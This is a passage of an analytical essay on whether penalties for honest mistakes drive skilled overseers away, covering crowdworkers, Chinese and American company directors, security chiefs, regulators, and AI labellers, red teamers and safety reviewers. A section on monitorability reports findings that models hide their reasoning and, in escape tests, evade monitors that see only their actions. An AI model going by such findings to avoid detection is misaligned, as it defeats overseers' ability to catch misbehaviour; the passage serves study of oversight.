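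This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments offered workers the same expected loss both under a clear rule and at the requester's discretion. The badly rated accounts had a reputation for low pay as well as unfairness, and the penalty offers were attractive partly because their basic pay looked high.

In theory, arbitrary penalties should also do more damage to the mix of workers, because they hurt careful people as much as careless ones. On Mechanical Turk, unfair treatment slowed recruitment but did not clearly drive away skilled workers, since those who avoided badly rated requesters don't seem to have been much more accurate than the rest.

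Clear rules are also easier to write for some tasks than for others. A requester can give workers a simple test for whether a string is copied correctly, but not for whether an ambiguous post is a threat. Workers have more reason to fear unfair rejection on tasks that require such judgment, and McInnis and colleagues found that workers avoided these tasks.

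## Company directors, security chiefs and regulators

Someone who reviews an AI system's safety at the company that built it has to catch other people's failures, sees only part of their work, and may be blamed when something goes wrong. Independent directors are in a similar position. They sit on a company's board to watch its managers for the shareholders, but they have no other job there and rely on documents the managers give them. Security chiefs and compliance officers work inside the company but depend on colleagues to follow their advice. Financial regulators work outside the firms they watch, but those firms can hire them away.

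### The Kangmei judgment

Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese drug company, admitted in 2019 that it had used false documents to overstate its cash by $4.3 billion. On 12 November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered it to pay investors 2.459 billion yuan. According to *中国特色证券特别代表人诉讼的溢出效应* (Li, Zhang and Shi, 2022), the former chairman, five other people and the auditors shared liability for the whole sum. Another 13 people were liable for 20, 10 or 5 per cent of it, depending on how much the court thought each was at fault.

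Five of the 13 were independent directors. According to Fortune (2021), each was liable for between 123 million and 246 million yuan, for a post that paid less than 200,000 yuan a year. Even the smaller amount is more than 600 years of that pay. Yicai Global's *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* reports that four of the five were university professors, and that the largest previous fine on an outside director was 200,000 yuan.

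The court treated these directors as negligent, not as fraudsters. But it can be hard to tell a careful director who believed a forged bank statement from one who never read it. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) argues that the Chinese market still does too little to deter fraud by controlling shareholders. If so, independent directors face huge penalties for a kind of fraud they can do little to prevent.

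A professor who gives up a directorship loses the fee but keeps a salary, so resigning is easy and premise 3 should hold.

### Who resigned

Jiang and Liang (2021) report in *问症中国独董20年* that independent directors at more than 30 companies resigned within two weeks of the judgment. An accounting professor told them that a company had asked for help finding a director, but that colleagues were now unwilling or afraid to serve.

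Li and colleagues counted resignations over the following month, separating those that the rules required, such as when a director had served the maximum six years, from the rest. There were 64 resignations that the rules didn't require, compared with 43 in the same month a year earlier. Required resignations, which the judgment can't have caused, rose by a larger percentage, from 11 to 18. The totals alone are therefore weak evidence that the judgment drove anyone away, and 64 people were less than 1 per cent of China's independent directors.

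More tellingly, directors were more likely to resign from companies that regulators had recently penalized or questioned, and from those with poor internal controls. Required resignations showed no such pattern. But risky companies may lose directors early even when the law hasn't changed. CEIBS's *Jumping off the Sinking Ship* describes research suggesting that independent directors leave before their terms end when they have private information that the company is heading for trouble.

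That explanation suggests that oversight may lose its more able directors, since it takes some skill to notice that the accounts look wrong. A less able director would see no reason to resign. The resignations can still be a useful warning. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Do the unusual resignations of independent directors affect auditors' professional judgment?*, found that auditors treated the resignations after Kangmei as a sign of risk, mainly by adjusting their fees. The warning is vague, though, because most companies gave the reason as "personal".

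Li and colleagues didn't measure how good the departing directors were. The South China Morning Post's *Independent directors quit as CSRC gets tough* reports that after China first fined an independent director, only 100,000 yuan, more than ten others resigned within about a year, including a noted Peking University economist. But newspapers are more likely to report the resignations of famous people, and a famous economist may be a poor judge of a company's accounts.

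### Whether the replacements were worse

Before the Kangmei judgment, a new securities law, in force since March 2020, had raised the penalties for directors of companies that misreport their finances. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exodus*, put the increase at 17-fold. They point out that this cuts the risk of a penalty that a director can accept by the same factor. If a directorship is worth 60,000 yuan a year more to someone than the time it takes, and the penalty is 300,000 yuan, the post is worth having as long as the yearly chance of a penalty is below 20 per cent. If the penalty rises to 5.1 million yuan, the chance has to be below 1.2 per cent.

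Beneish and colleagues found that directors resigned more often under the new law, especially at companies that were more likely to misreport or that paid directors less. Yang, one of the researchers, also found in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that directors who cared more about their reputations were especially likely to resign, and that their replacements had characteristics suggesting they were less able to monitor managers.

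This is the closest the Chinese evidence comes to showing the adverse selection that the argument predicts. But directors with a reputation to lose are not always the most skilled, and a director's characteristics only indirectly measure how well they monitor. The new directors might also have been weaker partly because good candidates already avoided the companies that were losing directors.

Lin (2024), in *Do minority shareholder protection laws benefit investors?*, found less sign of a decline. Lin compared 86 companies listed in both mainland China and Hong Kong, which the new law covered, with similar companies listed only in Hong Kong, which it didn't. More independent directors left the dual-listed companies after the law changed, but the companies mostly replaced them with demographically similar people. Lin had expected many of the departing directors to be "decorative" ones who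 did little monitoring, in which case the law would have removed some of the worst overseers.

Demographics are a poor measure of skill, however. The comparison is also weakened because departures had been falling in the first group and rising in the second before the law changed. Lin argues that this makes the later rise in the first group more striking, because it reversed a decline. The study covers only one year under the new law, which is too short a time to see whether companies struggled to recruit good directors later.

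China has since softened the sanction. Yang notes that new rules exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances, and Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* describes measures clarifying the limits of their liability. More companies also bought liability insurance. Gao and Shao (2026) found in *学者独立董事需要"安全感"吗？* that academic directors favour this insurance more than other directors do, partly because they see the job as riskier.

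### Better recruits after an American ruling

A 1999 American court ruling provides a more direct test of who takes these jobs. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, made it much harder for shareholders to bring class actions over misleading financial reports. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, Shen and Zou, 2024) compares the directors that companies in those states recruited in the three years before and after the ruling with those recruited by similar companies elsewhere.

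They scored each director on ten yes-or-no items. Five covered experience, such as having been an executive at a large listed company or at one that outperformed its industry. The other five covered credentials, such as degrees and financial or legal expertise.

After the ruling, the quality of new independent directors rose in the western states relative to elsewhere. The improvement came from people who were not already directors or senior executives of a listed company, and so had not been exposed to these lawsuits. There was little sign of improvement among recruits who already worked for listed companies or sat on their boards. The overall improvement was larger at companies that faced a greater risk of lawsuits and at those with few suitable candidates nearby.

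This is some of the best evidence for the argument about skilled overseers, because it measures the quality of the people who took the job and shows that a lighter threat attracted better ones. The malpractice studies mostly found the opposite. A likely reason is that a doctor's risk of being sued depends partly on their own care, while a director's depends heavily on what the managers do. Good and bad directors may therefore face about the same risk, which would satisfy premise 2.

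The score measures experience, though, not the ability to catch fraud. Much of the improvement came from recruits who had been executives at successful companies or at companies that had recently won patents. These recruits may be better at advising on strategy than at spotting false accounts.

Masulis and colleagues also looked at directors who left voluntarily and found little sign that the ruling helped companies keep good ones. They suggest that sitting directors have already shown they can tolerate the risk, and that they have ties to the company and knowledge of it that newcomers lack. In America, then, the threat of lawsuits seems to have put off good candidates without driving out good directors, a loss that an employer would miss by looking only at resignations.

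Sitting directors in China may have been more willing to leave because they faced a much greater threat than American directors, who rarely pay damages themselves. Masulis and colleagues mention two exceptions, WorldCom and Enron, where 20 former directors paid a total of $31 million, less than what two of the Kangmei directors might have owed.

### Directors who stay and object

Sanctions also seem to make directors more willing to oppose managers. Chinese companies have to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined 878,193 proposals at 3,728 companies between 2004 and 2019. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 met with any dissent.

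One study found that after regulators fined or banned a director for negligence, other directors who knew that person from a shared board became about twice as likely to dissent as directors with no such connection. The two groups had behaved alike beforehand, and the difference lasted for several years. It was larger at companies where penalties were more likely, which suggests that directors dissented more where there were more problems to object to.

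Li and colleagues found a similar change after Kangmei. From mid-November 2021 to the end of March 2022, independent directors cast 76 votes that withheld approval, compared with 18 in the same period a year earlier. Votes against rose from 7 to 31. In another 29 votes, directors said they were unable to give an opinion, which nobody had done the year before.

Directors may have cast those 29 votes because they read the accounts more closely, or to protect themselves by putting their doubts on record. Both help investors somewhat, but only closer reading makes a director better at finding fraud. Yang found that dissent over financial reporting often came shortly before a resignation, so some of the extra objections may have come from directors who were about to leave. The company would then get more scrutiny for a short time before losing the director.

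Directors whom regulators penalized went on to hold fewer independent directorships and earn less from each. This fits the rival view, provided the regulators penalized the right people.

### Security chiefs and compliance officers

Two American cases have shaped how security chiefs see their legal risk. In the first, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign confidentiality agreements. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

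Tim Brown was head of security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers used to break into American government agencies. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

Neither man was in court simply for failing to stop hackers. Sullivan's crime was concealment, which an honest security chief can avoid without special talent. Brown's case is more worrying for honest people, because it was about whether public statements matched the state of the company's defences, and a security chief may only partly control either. Brown paid no penalty in the end, but he spent two years as a defendant. That may still put people off, as unsuccessful accusations seemed to do with emergency doctors in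 Florida.

Compliance officers, who check that a company obeys the law, have faced similar cases. In 2014 the US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, former compliance chief of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million for failing to stop fraud by the company's agents. He settled in 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

In a 2024 survey of security chiefs by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds were concerned about personal liability, and about seven in ten said they wouldn't join a company that didn't offer liability insurance. People who say in a survey that they would turn down a job may not do so when offered one. The answers also read more as a demand for better terms, which a company can meet, than as a wish to leave the profession.

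A survey of American banks comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. Masulis and colleagues quote its finding that at 24.5 per cent of the banks that responded, fear of personal liability had led at least one person in the previous five years to refuse to become a director, resign as a director, or refuse to serve on or leave the committee that approves loans. But the survey came from an association of bank directors, which has an interest in lighter liability, and a single refusal in five years was enough for a bank to be included in that figure.

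There don't seem to be any studies of whether more security chiefs or compliance officers left after these cases, let alone whether the better ones did.

### Severe and vague criminal laws

Lerner and Yahya (2007) argue in *"Left Behind" After Sarbanes-Oxley* that harsh criminal laws can drive away the most law-abiding managers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The act raised the penalties for corporate fraud and made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, which made them overseers of other people's work.

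Lerner and Yahya imagine three kinds of manager. The ideal one takes sensible business risks but obeys the criminal law whatever it costs. The "swashbuckler" treats a possible conviction as just another business cost. The "bean counter" avoids risks of every kind.

In their example, obeying a law costs $200, the fine for breaking it is $10,000, and an offender has a 1 per cent chance of being caught and convicted. The expected fine is only $100, so the swashbuckler breaks the law, but the ideal manager spends the $200 to obey it. Traditionally, taking precautions helped protect the ideal manager from conviction, because a prosecutor had to prove a guilty mind and precautions were evidence of innocence. If the law is so vague or strict that careful people can also be convicted, the ideal manager pays for the precautions and still risks prison. The swashbuckler is less troubled by that risk,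 and so stays in the job.

Lerner and Yahya describe the case of Alfred Taylor, a manager at a failing chemical plant who repeatedly warned superiors about illegal discharges and eventually resigned in protest. Prosecutors used the warnings as evidence that Taylor had known about the discharges, and a court sent Taylor to prison. An overseer who learns from this case might decide to leave early or to write nothing down.

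Lerner and Yahya argue this but do not measure it. They cite a finance chief who resigned complaining of regulation, and a survey in which three-quarters of fraud examiners had the impression that fraud had become more common since the Act. Neither shows that honest managers left more often than dishonest ones. The examiners may have been finding more fraud because companies were looking harder.

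The argument also depends on the size and likelihood of the penalty. If the fine in the example rose to $30,000, the expected penalty would be $300, and a swashbuckler who calculates coolly would start to obey the law. Honest managers leave and dishonest ones carry on only if the penalty is large enough to scare cautious people but too unlikely to deter those who calculate the odds. Vague laws that prosecutors rarely enforce could have this effect, but a clear rule with regular inspections would not.

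### Why regulators lose their best staff to banks

Skilled overseers may leave even if nobody penalizes them. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, model how people of high and low skill choose between working for a bank and for the agency that polices banks. In the model, skill is equally useful in both jobs, and the only penalties are for bankers who cheat and get caught.

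Crucially, the model assumes that people get something from regulatory work besides pay, such as a sense of public service. This makes the agency less likely to recruit good people, because the benefit is the same size for everyone and so gives the agency a proportionally larger discount on cheaper staff.

Suppose that less skilled people succeed in half their cases and banks pay them $100,000 a year, while skilled people succeed in 80 per cent and banks pay them $160,000. Both groups value working for the agency at an extra $20,000 a year, after allowing for the chances to cheat that they would have as bankers. The table shows what the agency has to pay, first without any penalty for its staff and then with one that is as bad for each of them, in money or worry, as a $40,000 cut in annual pay.

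| | Less skilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at a bank | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Pay needed at the agency | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Agency's cost for each 100% of success | $160,000 | $175,000 |
| Pay needed with the penalty | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Agency's cost for each 100% of success, with the penalty | $240,000 | $225,000 |

Without the penalty, the agency gets more for its money by hiring less skilled people. If it employs both kinds and bank pay then rises by 10 per cent, the skilled can gain $16,000 by moving and the less skilled only $10,000, so the skilled leave first. In the model, a financial boom therefore leaves fewer and weaker regulators to watch more bankers, and cheating increases. In another version, regulatory work is valuable because it teaches skills, and those who learn the most move to banks in mid-career.

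Bond and Glode quote a newspaper report that resignations at Britain's financial regulator doubled in one quarter of 2010. Banks had started hiring again, but the government had also just announced that it would break up the regulator, and the report has no information on how good the leavers were. Their model is more useful for explaining why premise 1 might hold than for proving that it does. It probably applies wherever the overseen industry pays for the skills that oversight needs, as AI companies do.

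The last two rows of the table extend the model to a question that Bond and Glode don't address. Once the job is unpleasant enough that the agency has to pay everyone extra to do it, skilled people become better value, because the agency needs fewer of them and so pays the extra amount to fewer people. A penalty can therefore raise the average skill of an agency's staff, if the agency is free to raise pay and can tell who is skilled.

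The penalty could still weaken oversight. With a budget of $7.2 million, the agency in the example could originally employ 90 less skilled people, who together would do the work of 45 people who never failed. After the penalty, its best choice would be 40 skilled people, who would do the work of only 32.

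## AI labelling, red teaming and safety review: who bears which penalty

Labellers, red teamers and safety reviewers do much of the work of overseeing AI systems, but only labellers regularly lose money for honest errors. Labellers grade and correct what a model produces. Red teamers attack a system in its owner's interest, to find its failures before others do. Safety reviewers judge whether a system is fit to release or to keep running.

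### Labelling

A growing share of labelling goes to professionals. They write rubrics (checklists that define a good answer in their field), use them to grade a chatbot's answers, or check other people's grading. *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 of these workers. Many worked for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers and says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week.

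Pay varies widely. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more for other specialists. One Mercor project, tagging videos for Meta, paid $21 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) found a median of $15 an hour among 160 American data workers. TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented.

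Researchers who build public datasets sometimes publish their sanctions. *EmoBench-UA* (2025), a collection of Ukrainian texts labelled by emotion, punished neglect by permanently banning anyone who submitted three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each. It also used hidden audit items, and anyone who got fewer than 40 per cent of them right over the last ten pages received a temporary ban and had to retrain.

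The second rule could punish honest error, but it is so lenient that skilled labellers face little risk from it. If those ten pages contain ten audit items, a labeller who is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of falling below the limit, while one who is right half the time has a 17 per cent chance.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a harsher case. Researchers collecting people's preferences between AI answers removed more than 350 labellers for failing checks. Some checks measured only attention, but others judged the quality of written comments, and a conscientious person could fail those. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, the researchers told labellers when agreement in their language was low and asked them to review their work, without saying which answers were in doubt. This approach doesn't reduce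 anyone's pay, though it might tempt a labeller to guess what the others had written.

The commercial platforms are harder to assess. Only 14 per cent of the workers in the union survey said their employer had made its criteria completely clear. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those were not paid during the suspension. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI, was suspended for three months before a manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them for no good reason.

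Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer who knew less about the subject had marked them down, and that managers discouraged appeals and advised producing more good work to raise the average. If this is common, it supports premise 2, as it does for content moderators whose checkers know less than they do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a dataset that Scale AI helped to produce, gives a more favourable account, with trained specialists who review pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous complaints. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can have an appeals procedure while its busy project managers discourage workers from using it.

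Targets can also be much stricter than the 40 per cent in the Ukrainian project. One worker in Texas told the union that the employer expected 97 per cent accuracy under guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers raters had to judge. In audits of 100 items, a rater who is right 98 per cent of the time will miss that target about one time in seven, even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

### Penalties for being slow

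Many labellers seem to worry more about speed than accuracy. In *You Could Be Next*, workers say Mercor's managers threatened to remove people who took too long. One worker saw colleagues admit in the project's chat that they had run over time on a tricky task, and they were gone by the next day. He began turning off the monitoring software and working unpaid to appear faster.

A penalty for slowness falls on people who get difficult tasks or insist on checking. It can also cause the neglect that other penalties are meant to prevent. One retail expert's job was to write requests that a model would fail. Her target was cut from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned to chatbots for help, which the labelling companies forbid. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors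 audit them for this kind of shortcut. She could therefore have lost the job either for working too slowly or for using chatbots to speed up.

Others skip the hard cases. In the union survey, more than 60 per cent of workers with time targets skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time allowed was too short, and a third did so every week. Like the surgeons who turned away the sickest patients, these workers stayed in the job but didn't use their skill on the cases where it might have mattered most.

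### Which labellers leave

Some experts do have good alternatives. An attorney who can earn $400 an hour grading a chatbot can presumably also practise law, and Bianet mentions people who label in the evenings on top of a full-time job. These people could stop without losing their main income. But high pay doesn't always attract experts. Huang and colleagues found that very high rates on Mechanical Turk drew spammers and made careful workers hurry.

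Many other skilled labellers have no better options. Futurism describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. A graphic designer in *You Could Be Next* had lost 85 per cent of her work in a year. For these people, AI has lowered the value of the skill that qualifies them for the job. Premise 1 may therefore be true for lawyers and false for illustrators, even if both judge a model's work in their field equally well.

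Mercor ended the designer's project early, removing about 5,000 workers, and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. Thousands accepted, even though a guaranteed pay cut of 24 per cent is worse than most fines would be. But the article doesn't report how many refused or whether they had been the better workers. Mercor may be able to find out from its own records.

Much of the turnover in labelling isn't caused by mistakes. Longreads (2026) quotes a screenwriter who was "hired and fired" on seven projects across four platforms between February and April. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. Losing work because a project ends for everyone isn't a penalty, though it may feel like one.

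Job insecurity weakens the sanctions for mistakes. People take care to avoid dismissal partly because they expect good work to keep them in the job. One labeller with a doctorate told the union that colleagues lost their jobs at random, however well they worked. In those conditions, threatening to dismiss people for errors produces less extra care, because avoiding errors protects them from only one of the ways they could lose their jobs.

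### Red teamers who are paid only when the model fails

Some red teamers work for the same companies as labellers. One former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model fail and earning nothing if it didn't.

Testers who lose money when they fail to break a model may have been neither careless nor mistaken. A model that withstands two hours of skilled attack may be safe against that kind of attack, which is useful for its developer to know. The penalty also gives testers a reason to report a doubtful failure by the model as a real one.

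The scheme also becomes harsher as models improve. Suppose each success pays $100. An experienced tester succeeds in 75 per cent of sessions and could earn $60 elsewhere in the same time. A novice succeeds in 50 per cent and could earn $30 elsewhere, so both take the work. The developer then trains a more robust model, and their success rates fall to 50 and 35 per cent. The experienced tester now expects $50 and leaves, while the novice expects $35 and stays. The safer model is therefore left with the weaker tester, which partly explains why its record looks better.

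### Bans and legal threats for outside testers

Independent red teamers risk being punished by a company for testing its chatbot, rather than for missing a flaw. Nobody has hired them to find anything, so a university researcher who misses a dangerous flaw loses nothing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a conflict between safety testing and companies' terms of service. The terms forbid people to make a model produce harmful material, which a safety test may have to do. The company may suspend the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, lost several Midjourney accounts after showing that the image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

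Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over research done in good faith and reported responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The second is harder to offer, because a company watching its traffic can't easily tell a researcher from someone who wants the harmful material. They therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could set up an independent appeals process for suspended users.

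*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It recommends a standard report form, disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour and cover more than conventional security bugs, and a way to send reports to every developer whose system may share the flaw. The form would help honest testers in particular, because a company is less likely to mistake a documented test for an attack.

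Companies have taken some steps towards this. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic began paying invited testers up to $15,000 that year for finding general ways round its safeguards, and later raised the maximum to $25,000. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. But a company's promise covers only testing it has agreed to, and a company that promises not to sue can still close a tester's account.

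American copyright law offers AI safety researchers little help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt their research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not from the ban.

The risk of a ban may well rise with skill, since a tester who succeeds produces more forbidden material and has more to publish. Skilled testers can also leave for a job inside an AI company or ordinary security work, or switch to studying models on their own computers, where no company can ban them. Those who switch still oversee AI, but the companies that ban the most testers get the least outside scrutiny.

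### Losing points for an invalid report

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, penalize honest mistakes only when they are false alarms. On HackerOne, a valid report normally adds 7 points to the reporter's reputation. A report that the company closes as not applicable loses the reporter 5 points, and spam loses 10. An informative report that needs no fix leaves the score unchanged. Companies can limit reports from people whose average score per report is too low.

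For conventional security bugs, this penalty falls mostly on the unskilled, which is the opposite of premise 2. Excluding reports that score zero, someone whose reports are valid five times in six averages 5 points per report, while someone whose reports are valid one time in four averages minus 2.

Suppose the stronger reporter finds something with a 75 per cent chance of being a real flaw. Reporting it would earn her 4 points on average, less than her usual 5, so she can expect it to lower her average. The weaker reporter could expect the same finding to raise his. The reporters whose doubts are most worth hearing therefore have the most reason to withhold them. Which mistakes are penalized also matters, since a labeller penalized only for misses flags everything, and a bug hunter penalized only for false alarms holds reports back.

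This matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where an exploit usually either works or doesn't. A model may misbehave once in 50 attempts, and companies disagree about which misbehaviour counts as a flaw.

Reputation penalties also do little to people who have no reputation to lose. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, closed its bug bounty programme in January 2026 after it received many worthless reports, often written with AI. Someone who sends such reports from a new account can abandon it afterwards, but a reporter with ten years of good findings can't do that without losing their record.

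### Which laws punish a safety reviewer

The main AI laws put their penalties on companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations to appoint competent overseers. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Breaking them can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

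The Act's fines apply to developers, organisations that use the systems, and others in the supply chain. An employee who oversees a hiring system and misses a discriminatory decision is none of these. But an individual who uses a system professionally and on their own authority counts as a user organisation under the Act, so a self-employed recruiter could in principle be both the overseer and the one fined.

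California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break its rules on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law fines the person who carried out a faulty safety assessment.

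SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger. It does not protect them from penalties for mistakes, so a company could still dismiss someone whose assessment missed a danger. Contractors may not be covered at all.

Older laws can still apply to individuals. Prosecutors didn't need an AI law to charge the safety driver in the Uber crash, and a reviewer who signed a false public statement could face the kind of accusation that has worried security chiefs. For now, though, a safety reviewer who makes an honest error mainly risks losing a job or a reputation, and there don't seem to be any data on how often that happens.

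### When the same reviewer starts to miss more

Reviewers' error rates can rise even if the reviewers don't change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release.

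AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often avoided detection by a monitor that could see only their actions. The monitor is usually another AI model, so a human reviewer who depends on its alerts may not get one. The institute had an incident during its own testing, which suggests that even specialists can't rely on catching everything.

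A fixed accuracy target would then penalize reviewers for a change in the models, and the best reviewers' risk of a sanction would rise most. Suppose an employer sanctions anyone with more than five errors in 100 audit items, and new models lower everyone's accuracy by two percentage points even though reviewers are as careful as before. A reviewer whose accuracy falls from 97 to 95 per cent would see her monthly risk of a sanction rise from 8 to 38 per cent. For a colleague whose accuracy falls from 92 to 90 per cent, the risk would rise from 82 to 94 per cent.

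### New posts inside the laboratories

The number of these jobs may soon grow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation whose provisions include embedding evaluators in AI companies with employee-like access. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. He says that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

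An employer or the public might blame an embedded evaluator for missing a danger, and the company they are embedded in might punish them for finding one. The second risk resembles the bans on outside testers. How much it matters will depend on who pays the evaluators and who can remove them.

The people who could do this work well can often build AI systems too. Like the regulators in Bond and Glode's model, the most skilled might be the first to move to industry when its pay rises, even if they face no penalties for mistakes.

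### How the premises apply to each role

Nobody appears to have measured whether sanctions affect who takes or stays in any of the three roles. The table separates measured or reported findings from inferences.

| | Labelling | Red teaming | Safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skilled people have better options | True of some fields only; based on pay rates and workers' accounts | Probably true; inferred from demand for security skills | Probably true; inferred from the model of banks and regulators |
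| 2. The sanction doesn't fall mainly on the unskilled | Plausible; workers report it, but nobody has measured it | Probably true of bans (inferred); mostly false of bounty scores (follows from the scoring rules) | Plausible; the decline in monitorability is measured, its effect on reviewers inferred |
| 3. People leave or decline | Weak so far; thousands accepted a pay cut | Researchers report fear of bans; no count of those who stopped | Inferred from company directors |
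| 4. Lost skill outweighs added care | Doubtful for simple tasks, more likely for expert ones; inferred from proofreading and arithmetic | Likely for bans, which add no care | Unknown |

For labelling, premise 4 depends on the task. Fear of rejection made Mechanical Turk proofreaders catch enough extra mistakes to make up for a large loss of skill, but anyone can find spelling mistakes by looking harder. Suppose that experts catch 90 per cent of the errors in a chatbot's medical advice and novices catch 20 per cent, and that a penalty raises the experts' rate to 93 per cent while the novices, who don't know what to look for, stay at 20. A team that was half experts then catches fewer errors than before if the experts' share falls below 48 per cent. Extra care from novices is least able to replace expertise in the kind of work for which platforms pay experts.

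Banning a red teamer doesn't make anyone test more carefully, so no added effort offsets the loss of researchers. A ban does stop some people who want to misuse the system. A company would have to weigh that benefit against the flaws that researchers no longer look for, and both are hard to observe. Well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia seemed to leave after a much milder rebuff, but the parallel is rough because most of them had invested far less than a professional researcher has.

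Safety review most resembles the work of company directors. In America, a lighter threat of lawsuits seemed to help companies recruit directors with better records, but not to help them keep the good directors they already had. If safety reviewers respond in the same way, a harsh personal penalty would do most of its damage by deterring candidates for the new evaluator posts who already have secure jobs. The penalty could still be worthwhile if reviewers were neglecting their duties, but there is no evidence yet on how often they do.

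## Ways to hold overseers to account and keep the skilled

An employer who worries about driving off skilled overseers could stop penalizing mistakes altogether. The danger is that overseers would then take less care.

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, looked for this effect in American birth records from 1989 to 2001. They separated complications that a doctor can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, from those a doctor can't, such as a breech birth. After a state capped noneconomic damages, preventable complications rose by about 6 per cent. Unpreventable ones didn't change, which suggests the patients were much the same and the care was worse.

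Currie and MacLeod also studied a change in who pays. Under the traditional rule, a patient could collect the whole award from any one defendant, so a hospital might pay for an obstetrician's mistake, or an obstetrician for a nurse's. Some states changed this so that only a defendant at least half to blame could owe the whole award. Preventable complications then fell by about 13 per cent. Their explanation is that a doctor's liability now depended more on that doctor's own care. This result held when they examined each reform by itself, but the result for caps held only when they accounted for other reforms that states often passed at the same time.

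Currie and MacLeod attribute both results mainly to care. But they followed births rather than doctors, so some of the extra complications after a cap could have come from claim-prone doctors moving in, as Lieber's and Seabury's work suggests.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects or none. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages don't generally make patients' outcomes worse. It warned that a study can find no effect because its estimates are imprecise. The Kentucky Hospital Association, which has an interest in lighter liability, funded the review. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found almost no effect on several measures of care. Its estimates suggest that the heavier liability in states without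 a cap reduces hospital deaths from certain conditions by at most 2 per cent. One exception is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states adopted caps.

Lighter malpractice penalties therefore sometimes worsen care, but usually too little to measure. The effect may be larger for people who aren't insured against penalties, such as the Mechanical Turk proofreaders, who found fewer mistakes when they no longer had to fear rejection.

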